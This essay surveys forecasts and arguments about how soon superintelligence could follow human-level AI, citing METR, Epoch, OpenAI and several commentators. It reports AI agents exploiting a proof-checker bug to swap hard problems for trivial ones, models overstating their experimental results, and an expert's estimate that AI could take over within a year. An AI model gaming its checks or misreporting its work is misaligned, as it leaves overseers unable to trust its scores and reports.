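| Bottleneck | How it could delay superintelligence | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training material | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep up with demand | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Current methods | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | Research into new methods, with help from AI |
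| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| New concepts | AI trained on human ideas can't form its own | Learning from direct contact with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level well enough to improve it | AI that helps to create tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Competition between companies and between countries |

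Genewein and colleagues don't estimate how long any of these would delay superintelligence. They doubt that the increasing difficulty of research would be a major obstacle once AI can do the research. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training more people takes years, but if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. Those researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and factories would still need time to build new chips.

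The difficulty of recognising superintelligence (the evaluation bottleneck) could also delay its arrival. Developers improve AI by scoring what it does, so a flawed score rewards the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, so AI might help catch such cheating. But if nobody notices such a flaw, the scores can keep rising while the AI gets no better at mathematics.

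A more speculative bottleneck is that AI may be unable to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. If today's AI has a similar limitation, a single system might stay near human level until it could form concepts from its own observations and test them. Progress would then depend on the speed of physical experiments. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether AI has this limitation, since a system can solve a famous problem by combining existing ideas in a new way.

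### A gap of months

The case for a short gap became stronger in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

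Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure.

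They also see a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If both milestones arrive in 2027, AI would go from mastering AI research to mastering nearly everything in less than a year. Another model they cite, by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Others drew even more alarming conclusions from METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

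In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. The report doesn't show that an AI that excels at this research would soon excel at everything else. To master other fields, the AI may need data that it can't collect in a data centre. For example, it could design a better learning algorithm overnight but would still have to wait months to find out how patients respond to a new drug.

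Tadepalli also doubts that AI is speeding up research as much as the forecasters think. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. The calculation seems to assume that making researchers 7 times as fast is as useful as having 7 × 7 = 49 times as many, because one fast researcher needs less coordination than many slow ones. Under that assumption, about 2% of the researchers could do as much with the AI as all of them could without it.

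OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) asked the company's own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was much lower. They would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, since 1 / 1.3² is roughly 0.6. Tadepalli estimates that this would make overall progress 10–12% faster, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Because GPT-5.2 was already useful, comparing the latest AI with it leaves out part of what AI contributes. The answer also comes from a different company from the one METR studied.

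Another explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. According to a model that Tadepalli cites, doubling that power relative to its usual trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main cause, but it did not rule out an increase in computing power for experiments.

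### Can AI do AI research yet?

OpenAI's own figures show rapid but uneven progress. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

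Inventing new methods is harder. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models had to find a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

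*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) presents two case studies that support the same conclusion. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Like Epoch's experiment, these studies tested models that were no longer the best by December, so they are better evidence of what AI found difficult than of how long the difficulty will last.

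Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that automating every task in a job would not automate the whole job. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next. His precedent is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He thinks people should expect AI research to go the same way by default, though he doesn't claim that it must.

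Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the effect would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a process, each improvement leads to another one *r* times as large, and the total effect is

1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. If *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is 5 to 10 times too low, the total is only 1.11 to 1.25 times the original improvement. AI would then speed up progress without causing an explosion. But *r* could rise as AI gets better at research, so a low value in 2026 doesn't rule out an explosion later. Naam also wrote in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's report has since contradicted this.

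The economist Noah Smith summarises the wider dispute in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further advance takes more resources and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both fields AI can practise thousands of times and check the results. He points out that in mathematics, AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

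The comparison with mathematics holds for some parts of AI research. A researcher can measure whether a new training method reduces a model's errors, for instance, but may need an expensive experiment to find out whether it still works on the largest models. It is harder to check whether a researcher has chosen a good problem to study. The evidence from OpenAI and Epoch fits this pattern, since AI does best where success is clear. That evidence supports the view that AI will soon do much more of the research. It is weaker support for a gap of months between human-level AI and superintelligence, because the length of that gap also depends on fields where practice is slow and answers are hard to check.

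Smith is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that the debate matters much in practice. In his preface to Naam's article, he writes that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without one. If so, the dispute is about when phase two will come rather than whether. But the date matters for preparation, because a government that expects superintelligence in 2040 has time to pass laws and test them, while one that expects it in 2028 may not.

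### When the phases overlap

Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are. They also point out that an AI can read several books in seconds, memorise much of the internet and share what it has learned with its copies. Developers would have to remove these abilities on purpose to build an AGI that was no better than a human at any task.

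The length of the gap then depends on which tasks count and how many of them AI has to master. Suppose AI reaches the two levels on three tasks in these years:

| Task | AI matches people | AI is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 2026 | 2027 |
| Writing software | 2028 | 2030 |
| Managing a long project | 2033 | 2034 |

If each phase requires success on all three tasks, phase one begins in 2033 and phase two in 2034. By 2033, AI has been far ahead of humans at two of the three tasks for years. If phase one requires only most of the tasks, it begins in 2028, six years before phase two. Forecasters who agree on every date in the table could therefore still disagree about how long the gap is.

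Phase two can arrive before phase one if people use different standards for them. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks on all ten abilities for AGI, whereas Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to be far ahead only in "virtually all" domains. A machine with one persistent weakness could therefore be superintelligent without being AGI. This can't happen if both phases use the same people and the same tasks, and phase two requires success on at least as many tasks, because a machine that far surpasses those people at a task also matches them at it.

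AI might also pass through human level too quickly for anyone to notice, as some of the people Eliot describes expect. Chess shows that the passage can be slow or fast. Programs began to beat amateurs in tournaments in the 1960s but did not defeat the world champion in a match until 1997, so they spent about thirty years within the range of human ability. In 2017, AlphaZero started with only the rules and surpassed the best existing program after about four hours of training, so it must have passed through the whole human range in that time.

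Chess is a single task with clear rules, and AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself. General intelligence would probably take longer, but a sudden jump is still possible. If one missing ability, such as long-term memory, were holding AI back at many tasks, adding it could take AI from below human level to far above it at all of them. In that case, AI would only pass through phase one on its way to phase two.

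Overlap makes the two-phase definition less useful as a timetable, since no single date would separate a human-level era from a superhuman one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that we may do better to picture a series of major changes than a single transformation when AGI arrives. Mathematics could change years before medicine or government. The two phases could still apply to each field separately, as when Eliot allowed the legal singularity to begin in areas such as family law.

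### Could human-level AI be the last phase?

Some people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion still expect AI to surpass human level. Walsh argues against runaway growth, but in 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He thought we might have to "program much of this painfully ourselves". On his view, the second phase could therefore arrive around the middle of the century through ordinary engineering.

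One of Walsh's arguments is that human intelligence is one region on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice, not a special tipping point. It also varies from person to person, and those who say that AI will take off after reaching human level rarely explain whether it has to match an average person or the cleverest one. They may answer that humans are special because only humans can design intelligent machines. Walsh replies that this assumes what they need to prove, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start an intelligence explosion.

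This argument also counts against the idea that AI will stop at human level. If nothing special happens at that point, there is no more reason for progress to end there than for it to speed up. Walsh accepts that intelligence may have limits, just as nothing can travel faster than light, but he sees no reason to assume that such a limit is either close to human intelligence or far beyond it. Some problems will remain too hard for any computer, however intelligent, but a machine could still solve the others much better than people do.

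Paul Rosenbloom, in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, doubts that there is much room above human level. If he is right, machines might become better than any human without ever being far better, reaching Chalmers's AI+ but not AI++. That would count as phase two under DeepMind's top level, for which a small lead over every human is enough, but not under Bostrom's definition.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, at least if groups of AIs count. Even if no single system became more intelligent than a person, developers could run millions of copies, each much faster than a human. They find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence. This leaves open Rosenbloom's doubt about individual minds, and it assumes that large groups of AIs can work together effectively. But human organisations already achieve far more than any one person,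 so AI could go well beyond human level under a definition that counts groups.

People could also prevent a second phase. Lifland and colleagues call for AI companies to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and for governments to follow with an international agreement. Such limits would be defeaters in Chalmers's sense. Genewein and colleagues doubt that they would last, because companies and countries that hold back may lose ground to those that don't. A rule that capped AI at human level would also be hard to apply to systems that had already passed that level in mathematics but not in management.
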